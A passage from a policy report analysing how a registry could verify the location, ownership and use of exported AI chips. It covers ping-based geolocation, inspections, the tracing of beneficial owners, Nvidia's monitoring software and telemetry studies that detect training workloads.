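distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

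If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip replies in 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. But it could be anywhere within 1,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes Jakarta and all of peninsular Malaysia. A second landmark server narrows the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 400 km of that city, which excludes Jakarta.

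*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a refinement by Abdou and colleagues that would suit a registry. Their method starts from the owner's claimed location and, for each landmark server, uses trigonometry to calculate how far the chip could be from that location in every direction.

The chip is nearly always closer than the calculation suggests, because cables follow coasts and roads, routers hold data in queues, and the chip takes a little time to sign its reply. A chip 300 km away would have a round trip of 3 milliseconds over a straight, empty cable. If detours and queues add 7 milliseconds, the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the circle has a radius of 1,000 km. A verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which removes much of the delay from queues but none of the delay from detours. A slow reply therefore doesn't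 establish whether the chip is near or far.

A verifier can get a smaller circle by allowing for typical delays, but this makes cheating easier. If it assumes an effective speed of 100 km per millisecond because ordinary internet traffic is slow, a 10-millisecond reply would place the chip within 500 km. A smuggler who leased dark fibre, a private line without the usual congestion and routing, could reply just as quickly from nearly 1,000 km away. Using the full speed of light in fibre prevents this but widens the circle. Radio signals travel even faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier worried about radio relays would have to draw the circle at 1,500 km.

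IAPS puts the precision of these methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. Even 1,000 km is precise enough to rule out China for a chip in Johor, but not for one near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a 200 km radius around it includes Chinese territory. Ruling out China for a data centre there would require a very fast reply or a physical inspection.

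The landmark servers need protection too, because anyone who controls one can falsify its timings. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run them, to avoid conflicts of interest. IAPS would have the chip manufacturers set them up. Nvidia already estimates chip locations with its own software, and has required newer cloud companies outside the United States to install it since 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CSET's arrangement seems better for enforcement, because a manufacturer that runs the servers loses business when it exposes a customer.

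### Chips that do not reply

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected to a network, so the method wouldn't detect diversion while chips are in a shipping container or warehouse between export and installation. If nobody plugged in the servers from the $120 million Malaysian order during their weeks in the rented data centre, a ping system would have recorded nothing.

The registry could make that silence informative by setting a deadline for each new chip's first reply. A chip that missed the deadline, or that replied for months and then stopped, would become a lead. IAPS lists silent chips and sudden changes in a chip's reply time among the suspicious signs that regulators could look for. A sudden change may mean that someone has moved the chip, but it may also mean that a telecoms company has rerouted a cable.

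A chip can fail to reply for many innocent reasons. It may be a spare, it may be broken, or a firewall may be blocking the messages. Smugglers can exploit this by disconnecting a chip from the landmark servers and running it anyway. Ping-based verification lets an honest owner prove roughly where a chip is, but it usually won't find a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. If a chip expected in Johor stops replying, investigators still have to find out why.

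A stronger system would disable or slow any chip whose location it couldn't confirm. IAPS calls this region locking and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in certain parts of the world. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not call for kill switches, so smugglers could probably keep using chips that don't report their location at full speed.

### CSET's comparison of methods

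CSET published the most systematic comparison of location checks in September 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and two colleagues reviewed five classes of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. The last class covers satellite positioning such as GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

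GPS can place a device to within 3 metres, far more accurately than any ping, but accuracy alone isn't enough. According to IAPS's 2024 paper, someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment. GPS also works poorly inside data centres, where the building blocks the satellite signals.

IAPS's 2026 guide rated several of the same methods for effectiveness, and its ratings partly conflict with CSET's findings.

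| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | IAPS effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes | High |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspections | No | High |
| Video inspections | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
| GPS and network-based estimates | No | Not rated |

IAPS and CSET disagree most clearly over mail-in inspections. In IAPS's version, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from China in time. IAPS acknowledges that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with the right number attached, and wants staff trained to spot this. CSET's stricter verdict seems fair if staff only read the label. Powering up the chip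 and checking its key as well would make the method much more secure, but embassies would need equipment and secure storage.

AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre, which makes video inspections less reliable. IAPS suggests that the auditor ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as open a certain rack or hold up a code. This makes a feed harder to fake, but the auditor still sees only what the camera shows.

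CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. The June text of the Chip Security Act is less strict, since it would accept written assurances without any independent check of location.

### What the checks would cost

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, Feldgoise told Tavenner. CSET still concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections, because someone has to visit the site when a chip stops responding.

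It is impressive that the result holds in all 10 million scenarios, but they are combinations of inputs that the researchers chose, so they don't count as 10 million separate pieces of evidence. Nobody has run either method on a large scale against real smugglers. The comparison would favour pings too much if the scenarios underestimated how many smugglers can fake a reply, or how much time staff would spend on chips that fail to reply for innocent reasons.

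Separate estimates from IAPS suggest the options are closer in cost. Its 2026 guide estimates that the firmware for a ping system would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. For 500 servers, IAPS's range works out to $5,000 to $25,000 per server each year.

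IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspection visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That works out to about $3,000 per visit, which seems low if inspectors have to travel abroad.

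On these numbers, inspections would cost no more than the landmark servers for up to a million chips, but more than the most expensive ping network above five million. That fits CSET's view that pings scale better as companies deploy more chips. These costs cover different kinds of checks, since pings can test every connected chip many times a day, whereas inspectors visit some sites and look closely at a few servers. The 95 percent figure assumes that inspectors visit larger sites more often, so a smuggler who spread chips over many small sites would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

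CSET is cautious about the benefits of either method. It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET's report warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Older chips

Many of the millions of AI chips already in use may not need new hardware to join a ping system. A rudimentary version already works on the H100, according to IAPS, although Nvidia reportedly planned to introduce its own version on the later Blackwell chips. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the communication hardware. A former Intel firmware engineer told the publication that this would not be much work.

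Getting the update onto the chips is harder than writing it, because owners would have to install it and smugglers have no reason to. Each chip also needs a secret key that only it holds. If a chip left the factory without a suitable key, someone would have to add one later and confirm that it went into the right chip, probably by reading the serial number, so the key would be only as trustworthy as that number.

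The Chip Security Act may not require a security mechanism on these chips either. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, covers products that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which arguably leaves out an H100 that has stayed with the same Malaysian operator since 2024.

For chips that can't reply to a ping, the registry would have to rely on serial numbers, owners' declarations and occasional inspections. It could still include these chips, as long as each entry showed the method and date of the last location check. An investigator could then distinguish an H100 that replied to a ping yesterday from an A100 whose location comes from a form its owner filed two years ago.

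## What would ownership records add to location?

Even a perfect location check can't show whether a chip is there legally. Suppose a ping and an inspector both confirm that a server installed in 2025 is at its registered address in Johor. If a Malaysian bank owns it, the sale probably needed no US licence. If the owner is a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen, the sale did need one, although the server and the building would look the same. A Malaysian owner might instead be renting the whole machine to a Chinese AI developer. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know who owns the chip and who is using it.

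### Five roles behind one chip

The Chip Security Act would have Commerce record a single "current end user" for each product, but at least five parties can matter. In an invented example, a Malaysian company called Kenari Compute buys 100 eight-chip H100 servers in 2025. Kenari belongs to Northlake Holdings, which is headquartered in Singapore. A Singapore lawyer holds most of Northlake's shares on behalf of Mr Lin, an investor in Shenzhen. Kenari installs the servers in a building run by Tebrau Data and rents all 800 chips to Brightriver, an AI developer in Hangzhou.

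| Role | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The company that holds title to the chip | Kenari Compute, Malaysia |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the legal owner's corporate chain | Northlake Holdings, Singapore |
| Beneficial owner | Whoever ultimately owns or controls these companies, regardless of the names on their papers | Mr Lin, Shenzhen |
| Data-centre operator | The company that houses and runs the servers | Tebrau Data, Malaysia |
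| Remote customer | The company that uses the chips over a network | Brightriver, Hangzhou |

A registry with one field for the end user would probably list Kenari. The entry would be accurate but would hide both connections to China.

The ultimate parent matters most for the original sale, because US rules depend on where that company has its headquarters. Northlake's is in Singapore, so the sale looks lawful. Mr Lin's home in Shenzhen does not change this, because the test applies to companies, not the people who own them. But his name would give BIS a reason to ask whether anyone really runs Northlake from Singapore.

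Brightriver's 800 chips put it just above the threshold in a different rule. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to serve Chinese companies at roughly 760 H100s or more.

Ownership can also change without any chip moving. If Northlake sold Kenari to a company in Shenzhen, Kenari would still hold title to the servers, so a registry that relied on reports of chip transfers would not record the change. A better design would keep a record for each company, linked to its chips, and require a report whenever the company's parent or controlling owner changes. One report would then update all 800 entries.

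### The headquarters rule

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, wherever the buyer is.

For about a year, exporters had reason to doubt whether this rule still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the confusion to January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule moved the licence requirement for the most capable chips to another part of the regulations and merged it into a new worldwide requirement. In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it did not say what would happen to the older one.

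On 31 May 2026, BIS said that the headquarters rule had never lapsed. It argued that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new parts had not affected it. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated in June, confirmed that the headquarters rule also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

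Some officials in the Trump administration, however, spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap for nearly 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. An anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington two days before the guidance. Eighteen months seems too long, since BIS did not announce its non-enforcement policy until May 2025.

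BIS has the better legal argument. The requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, and an agency doesn't repeal a rule by declining to enforce other provisions adopted alongside it. But there seems to have been a gap in practice. Chinese AI companies bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Tom's Hardware, and apparently believed the purchases were legal. That belief would make criminal charges hard to prove. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had.

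One source told the South China Morning Post that the number of chips involved was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but that is one person's guess and could be far off. A registry that recorded the ultimate parent at each sale would have let BIS count the chips and see the trend well before an anonymous memo drew attention to it.

### Shell companies and nominees

Such a count would include only buyers who truthfully reported their parent companies. Others could use shell companies, which are registered but do little or no business of their own, or nominees, who act as shareholders or directors on another person's behalf. Both are legal in many countries and have ordinary uses, but they also let a smuggler fill in an ownership form with names that match official records without identifying who is in control.

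In the Kenari example, Northlake's share register would correctly list the Singapore lawyer. The agreement to hold the shares for Mr Lin would be a private document in the lawyer's office. Mr Lin could also place another company between Kenari and Northlake, registered in a jurisdiction that does not publish shareholders' names. An investigator would then have to ask that government for help to trace the ownership to Northlake.

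Some smugglers have used much simpler methods. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. Prosecutors allege that four people used it to buy AI chips for China and wrote fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand.

In another case, a buyer named Hsu ordered 2,400 H100 and H200 chips from the server maker Lenovo for $55.6 million. He falsely told Lenovo that they were for an AI company in Thailand, The Wire China reports. BIS agents detained the chips in Atlanta when he tried to export them in February 2025. A registry that copied the end user from Lenovo's paperwork would have recorded the wrong one.

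### Know-your-customer checks

The seller has the first chance to catch a false declaration. Under BIS's guidance, exporters must ask more questions when they see a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. They also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. But most checks are fairly thin, according to IAPS. Sellers usually collect a name, an address, an incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and only sometimes compare these with a local business register.

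For high-risk sales, IAPS proposes that exporters also collect the buyer's full ownership structure, including shareholding percentages, beneficial owners and directors, and the addresses where the chips will run. They would screen all these names against the government's lists of restricted parties, then submit a standard form to BIS confirming that they had verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. BIS's software would compare the forms with licences and shipment records, and flag large customers for whom no one had filed a form. A chip registry could take its first ownership entries from these forms.

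IAPS rates these checks as only moderately effective. Commercial screening services depend on corporate data that may be old or incomplete, and a sophisticated buyer can hide behind several layers of companies. The seller also wants the sale to go through. IAPS proposes that accredited auditors review the checks. This should help with careless sellers, but less with a buyer whose false documents are consistent.

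Another weakness is that the seller checks the buyer before the sale and may never check again. On 23 November 2026, BIS added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to buy US technology. The listing also covered six other entities, including a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A seller who checked the list in 2024 would not have found Megaspeed on it. With a registry, BIS could search for every chip linked to any of the seven entities on the day it listed them. It could also search before listing them to see which other companies shared their owners.

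### Comparing declarations with other records

Investigators can check an ownership declaration against records that someone else created for another purpose. The easiest to start with are company registers, which often give a formation date, an address, directors and shareholders. Prosecutors say that two Chinese nationals used a California company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that the company was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for those chips. A recent formation date proves little, since many AI companies are new, but a new company that places a large order deserves a closer look.

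Addresses are useful because someone can visit them. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* followed Megaspeed's business listings to a near-empty office in Singapore, a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur and a real data centre in Malaysia. An empty office is weak evidence against a holding company, which needs little space, but much stronger evidence against a company that claims to run hundreds of servers there, because servers need a great deal of power and cooling.

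Shared directors and shareholders can link companies that claim to be unrelated. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used corporate data to map the ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Such a cautious conclusion suggests that even specialists can establish little from outside. Common names also produce false matches, and a professional director may sit on the boards of dozens of unconnected companies. A registry could reduce both problems by collecting dates of birth or passport numbers, but it would then hold much more sensitive data.

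Checking payments would probably reveal the most. A smuggler can cheaply invent a Thai customer, but someone has to pay for the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, ALX Solutions received about $1 million from a company in China that was not the listed end user, and Janford's alleged scheme brought in nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million that originated there. Smugglers can route money through more shell companies, and an honest buyer's parent company or lender may also pay its bills. A registry could still record who paid for each order and from which country, as reported by the seller, and BIS could follow up when the payer had no obvious connection to the declared owner.

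Loan filings can also expose chips, because borrowers have to describe equipment they offer as security. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found a serial number for one of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks in Chinese loan filings, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack, which was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed, for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). With a registry, BIS could have looked up the serial number, found the last declared owner and asked how the rack got to Shanghai.

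A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a Blackwell server in documents for another loan. The company's parent is based in Tokyo, so an ownership record alone might not have aroused suspicion. The server's location was the problem, because Blackwell chips have always needed a licence to enter China.

### The H200 approvals

BIS faces a different ownership problem when the buyer is openly Chinese and applies for permission. Before Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Commerce Department had to review the companies involved for national security risks. The companies it approved in 2026 included New Matrix, which planned to assemble the chips into servers.

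Reporters for The New York Times then looked for New Matrix. Their article, republished as The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), describes the company's listed address in a Beijing industrial park as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the park's managers had no record of it. The company was 17 months old, and Chinese corporate records tied its owners to a private equity fund that the US blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to the fund.

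The fund is Wise Road, according to *NYT* (Times of AI, 2026), a summary of the same investigation. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder. The US had blacklisted the fund for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive semiconductor companies (Mills, 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. BIS said it carefully reviews every application for national security risks.

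An ownership field would have given BIS the names of the two owners, if New Matrix had answered honestly. The names alone would have meant little, because neither owner is reported to be on the blacklist. BIS would have found the connection only by searching for the owners in the records of other Chinese companies, as the reporters did, and it could have done that without a registry. A registry would mainly have made the search routine and easier to repeat across the roughly two dozen companies that reportedly have clearance to buy or handle H200s.

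The connection also would not have required BIS to refuse. A suspended rule would extend blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, but the reporting does not show that Wise Road owns that much of New Matrix, or any of it directly. BIS may have known about the ties and decided they were acceptable. In that case, an ownership record would not have changed the decision, but it could later have shown Congress or an inspector general what BIS knew at the time.

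New Matrix had approval to build servers, so the registry would also have needed to record who bought them. It isn't clear that anyone did. Times of AI reports that about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November, and Nvidia says that China itself strictly limits imports of the chip.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The US government has already tried to build a national database of beneficial owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, mainly to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous American companies. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began collecting reports in January 2024 and expected them from more than 32 million companies.

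Each company had to identify everyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. The second test mattered because five nominees with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold. For each person, the company reported a name, date of birth, home address, and the number and an image of a passport or similar document. Companies had 30 days to report changes. The law exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including banks and large companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US sales.

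FinCEN did not independently verify these reports before accepting them. It relied mostly on the threat of a fine and up to two years in prison for anyone who wilfully filed false information. The identity documents made it harder to invent an owner, but they could not show whether a real person was a nominee. A chip registry that copied this design would have the same weakness, and many of its nominees would be in countries where US prosecutors have little reach.

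The database lost most of its coverage before it was complete. Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report, but lawsuits delayed the deadline. In March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the law against American companies and their owners. FinCEN then issued a rule exempting every company created in the United States, which removed well over 99 percent of the companies it had expected to cover. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out any American owners.

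Even at its widest, the database would not have included the Malaysian shell company behind the $120 million order unless that company had registered in an American state. It was better suited to small US companies like Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions. But under the 2025 rule, a new Florida company controlled from Shenzhen would not have to report anything.

That gap matters more now that the November 2026 rule exempts qualifying buyers with an American parent. The exemption gives smugglers a reason to set up an American parent company, and BIS can't rely on the Treasury's database to find out who controls that company.

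## What could operating data reveal about a chip's use?

A registry that lists Kenari Compute as the owner of 800 chips in Johor still depends on Kenari to report who is using them. Operating data describes how a chip is running, such as its power draw and hours of use. Much of it comes from meters, machines and invoices, so it can contradict what the owner declares. If Kenari told BIS that its 100 servers were in storage while its room at the data centre drew a megawatt, BIS would have a good reason to visit.

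Operators already collect most of this data to run their buildings and bill their customers. It also reveals much more about a company's business than a serial number does, so a registry would need a reason to collect each field.

### Seven possible fields

The fields below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Field | Who already holds it | What it could show | Innocent cause of the same signal |
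|---|---|---|---|
| Active or silent | Operator; Nvidia, if its monitoring software is on | A chip has left its declared site | Breakdown, storage or a network fault |
| Firmware version | Operator; Nvidia, through its integrity checks | Someone has altered the chip's built-in software | A delayed update |
| Power draw | Operator, landlord, electricity company | Declared servers are missing or fake | Idle servers |
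| Hours of use | Operator, cloud company's billing system | A chip declared dead or stored is working | A repair or a test |
| Number of linked chips | Operator | A cluster could train a large model | Ordinary sharing of work between machines |
| Capacity sold to each customer | Cloud company | Chinese customers exceed the licence threshold, or nobody is renting the declared chips | Slow sales, or capacity that customers reserved and did not use |
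| Type of workload | Customer, sometimes the cloud company | A customer is training models after declaring other work | Scientific computing with a similar power pattern |

A chip may stop reporting for many innocent reasons, but its earlier readings can help explain why. A chip that logged memory errors for several days before it stopped reporting has probably broken. If 100 healthy servers stop reporting within an hour, the most likely cause is a power cut or a network fault, and they should soon start again. If they don't, they may be in a warehouse or on their way to China.

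A chip's firmware version would mostly show whether its operator was behind on updates. Firmware that didn't match the manufacturer's official copy would be more serious, because someone might have altered it to defeat a location check.

Power draw is a good test of whether declared servers exist. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the roughly 300 servers in the $120 million Malaysian order would have needed about 3 megawatts. If nobody plugged them in, the landlord's meter would have shown almost no electricity use. A new data centre waiting for cables or customers would have a similarly low reading. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case were non-working replicas, so a meter might have exposed them even though their serial-number stickers matched.

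Hours of use could support a stricter form of record-keeping that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "compute accounting". A data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The method was meant for treaties between governments. To detect smuggling, it would be enough to check whether a chip has logged any hours since its owner declared it destroyed.

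The number of linked chips matters because large training runs need many chips with fast connections, and because the November 2026 rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Many ordinary cloud companies work this way. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so a small cluster doesn't necessarily rule one out.

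### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia already collects several of these fields through software called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026.

The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors, the links between chips, and driver and firmware versions. It streams these to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner can see them on a dashboard. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public, so owners can check what it sends. The service also runs a daily integrity check. Each chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration,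 and Nvidia compares them with the official values. The software works on H100s, but the integrity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia describes a signature only for the integrity check, so an owner who controls the server might be able to falsify the power and usage readings.

BIS would have to ask for any of this data, and might ask too late. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed nearly two years or more after the US investigation of it began, so a one-year archive would no longer have held readings from the start of the investigation. Customers following the guide also sort their machines into "compute zones" by location, but they choose the labels themselves, so a zone called Johor is no better evidence of location than any other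 customer declaration.

Owners can turn the software off. Nvidia's *Usage*, a page of the software's manual, gives a command that deletes a server's credentials and stops it from sending data until the owner re-enrols it. The manual suggests using the command when retiring a machine or fixing a fault, so honest owners will sometimes stop sending data too. An owner can also stop the agent or save its readings to a local file.

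Nvidia's software was previously optional, but the company now requires newer cloud companies outside the United States to install it. Nvidia introduced the product for managing data centres and now describes it as a tool for verifying the location and identity of its chips, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. One Illinois reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle", but that it would install the software if that helped its customers get approval.

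The penalty for switching off the monitoring software is probably commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Losing that status would hurt a company that wanted more chips, but would matter little to a shell company that already had all the chips it needed. Coverage is also low so far. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, out of the millions in use.

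### Comparing capacity sold with declared customers

A compute-provisioning audit examines how much computing a cloud company has supplied to each of its customers. In IAPS's version, the cloud company does most of the work:

1. It collects its billing records and its logs of which chips it assigned to each customer.
2. It calculates the total number of operations each customer's chips performed: peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.
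3. It adds up all the jobs and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If Brightriver, the Chinese AI developer in the invented example, ran Kenari's 800 chips at 40 percent utilisation for half a year, they would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations. That is half the training compute above which the EU presumes a model has "high impact capabilities". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this threshold.

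This total would be the wrong figure for enforcing the November rule, which limits the capacity a data centre provides. A customer that rents 700 H100s for six months and one that rents 1,400 for three could have identical totals, but only the second exceeds the threshold of roughly 760. IAPS distinguishes total computing from capacity and says capacity is the relevant measure for this kind of limit. An audit under the rule should therefore report the most chips each customer had at any one time. It would also need each customer's ultimate parent so that the auditor could identify the Chinese companies.

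IAPS designed these audits to check limits on customers, but the same records could help find missing chips. Suppose the registry lists 4,000 chips at a cloud company's sites, and the company's records show that it never rented out or used more than 2,500 at once. The other 1,500 may be spares, idle because the company overestimated demand, or gone. Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia's inspectors could account for, and its billing records might have narrowed down the possible explanations.

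IAPS rates the audits as moderately effective and "relatively invasive". A customer can stay below a limit by dividing its work among several cloud companies, so IAPS suggests that these companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Resellers are another problem, because the customer in Kenari's books could be a Singapore company that rents the capacity to Brightriver. The audits also would not cover a company that runs its own chips and has no customers to bill.

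An auditor could also compare each customer's computing use with its line of business, and might question a biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips. IAPS rates this check as having low effectiveness, since a front company can choose a business that needs a lot of computing.

### Telling training from other work

Billing records show how much computing a customer bought, but not what the customer used it for. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting it to fit data, whereas inference runs a finished model to answer requests. The two place different demands on a chip, and researchers have tried to tell them apart without looking at the code or data.

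Until recently, most tests of whether operating data can reveal a chip's use involved operators who were not trying to hide it. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that classifiers using power, network and chip readings had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. Four studies began to do so later in 2026.

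*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The study ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, alternating between finding new ways to disguise training and improving the detector. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used a probe on the power supply of a single H200 to take 10 million readings a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also measured the current flowing to a GPU, but trained its detector only on permitted work, so that it flags anything unfamiliar.

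An inspector is more likely to get access to a building's power supply than to each chip's cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore simulates the power draw of a whole data centre. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

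| Study | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest workloads |
| Gargiulo | 97% accuracy | Tested four disguises as a first look |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms | Missed up to 73% of five-minute periods; caught at least 87% of runs over a day |
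| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with training, across five disguises |

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced government. Disguising training can also take more computing. In small-scale tests, the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' detector needed 93 to 267 percent more to reach the same result.

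False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the accuracy figures suggest. Suppose BIS monitored 10,000 undisguised jobs, of which 100 were forbidden training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 300 innocent jobs, so about three in four alerts would be wrong. If each of 1,000 GPUs produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the operator would face about 2,700 a day. The test's single false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but even 270 a day would overwhelm BIS.

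The test conditions also differed greatly from those in a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight datacentre chips at once, and Kimpson and colleagues used no measured data from a large facility. Other equipment with a similar power cycle would trigger Kimpson and colleagues' detector. Their meter must take at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill would not be detailed enough. If the suspect owns the chips, Rahman and Tajdari's method requires hardware that prevents the suspect from altering the readings.

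There is less evidence on network traffic alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting it rather than interpreting it. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow to take part efficiently in a larger training run. This would avoid false alarms, but the owner could no longer combine groups of chips for lawful work.

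For export enforcement, the type of workload is probably the least useful of the seven fields. The owner of a lawfully exported chip may generally train models on it, and a smuggled chip is illegal whatever it is running. Existing limits on use mostly concern purposes such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, which a power reading can't identify. IAPS also notes that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing. The November rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people are shown, but a detector that only distinguishes training from other work could not confirm that a customer was training a recommender.

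### The secrets in the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings would show how busy each chip was, though they do not include a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data or its settings. A rival cloud company could use the readings to work out how much capacity Kenari had not sold and how far it might cut its prices. A rival of Brightriver could see when a large training run began and ended, and perhaps guess when a new model would appear.

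Very frequent readings can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A registry would have little reason to collect data that detailed. Rahman and Tajdari's detector, using one reading a second, did about as well as Gargiulo's using 10 million readings a second, although their tests were not identical.

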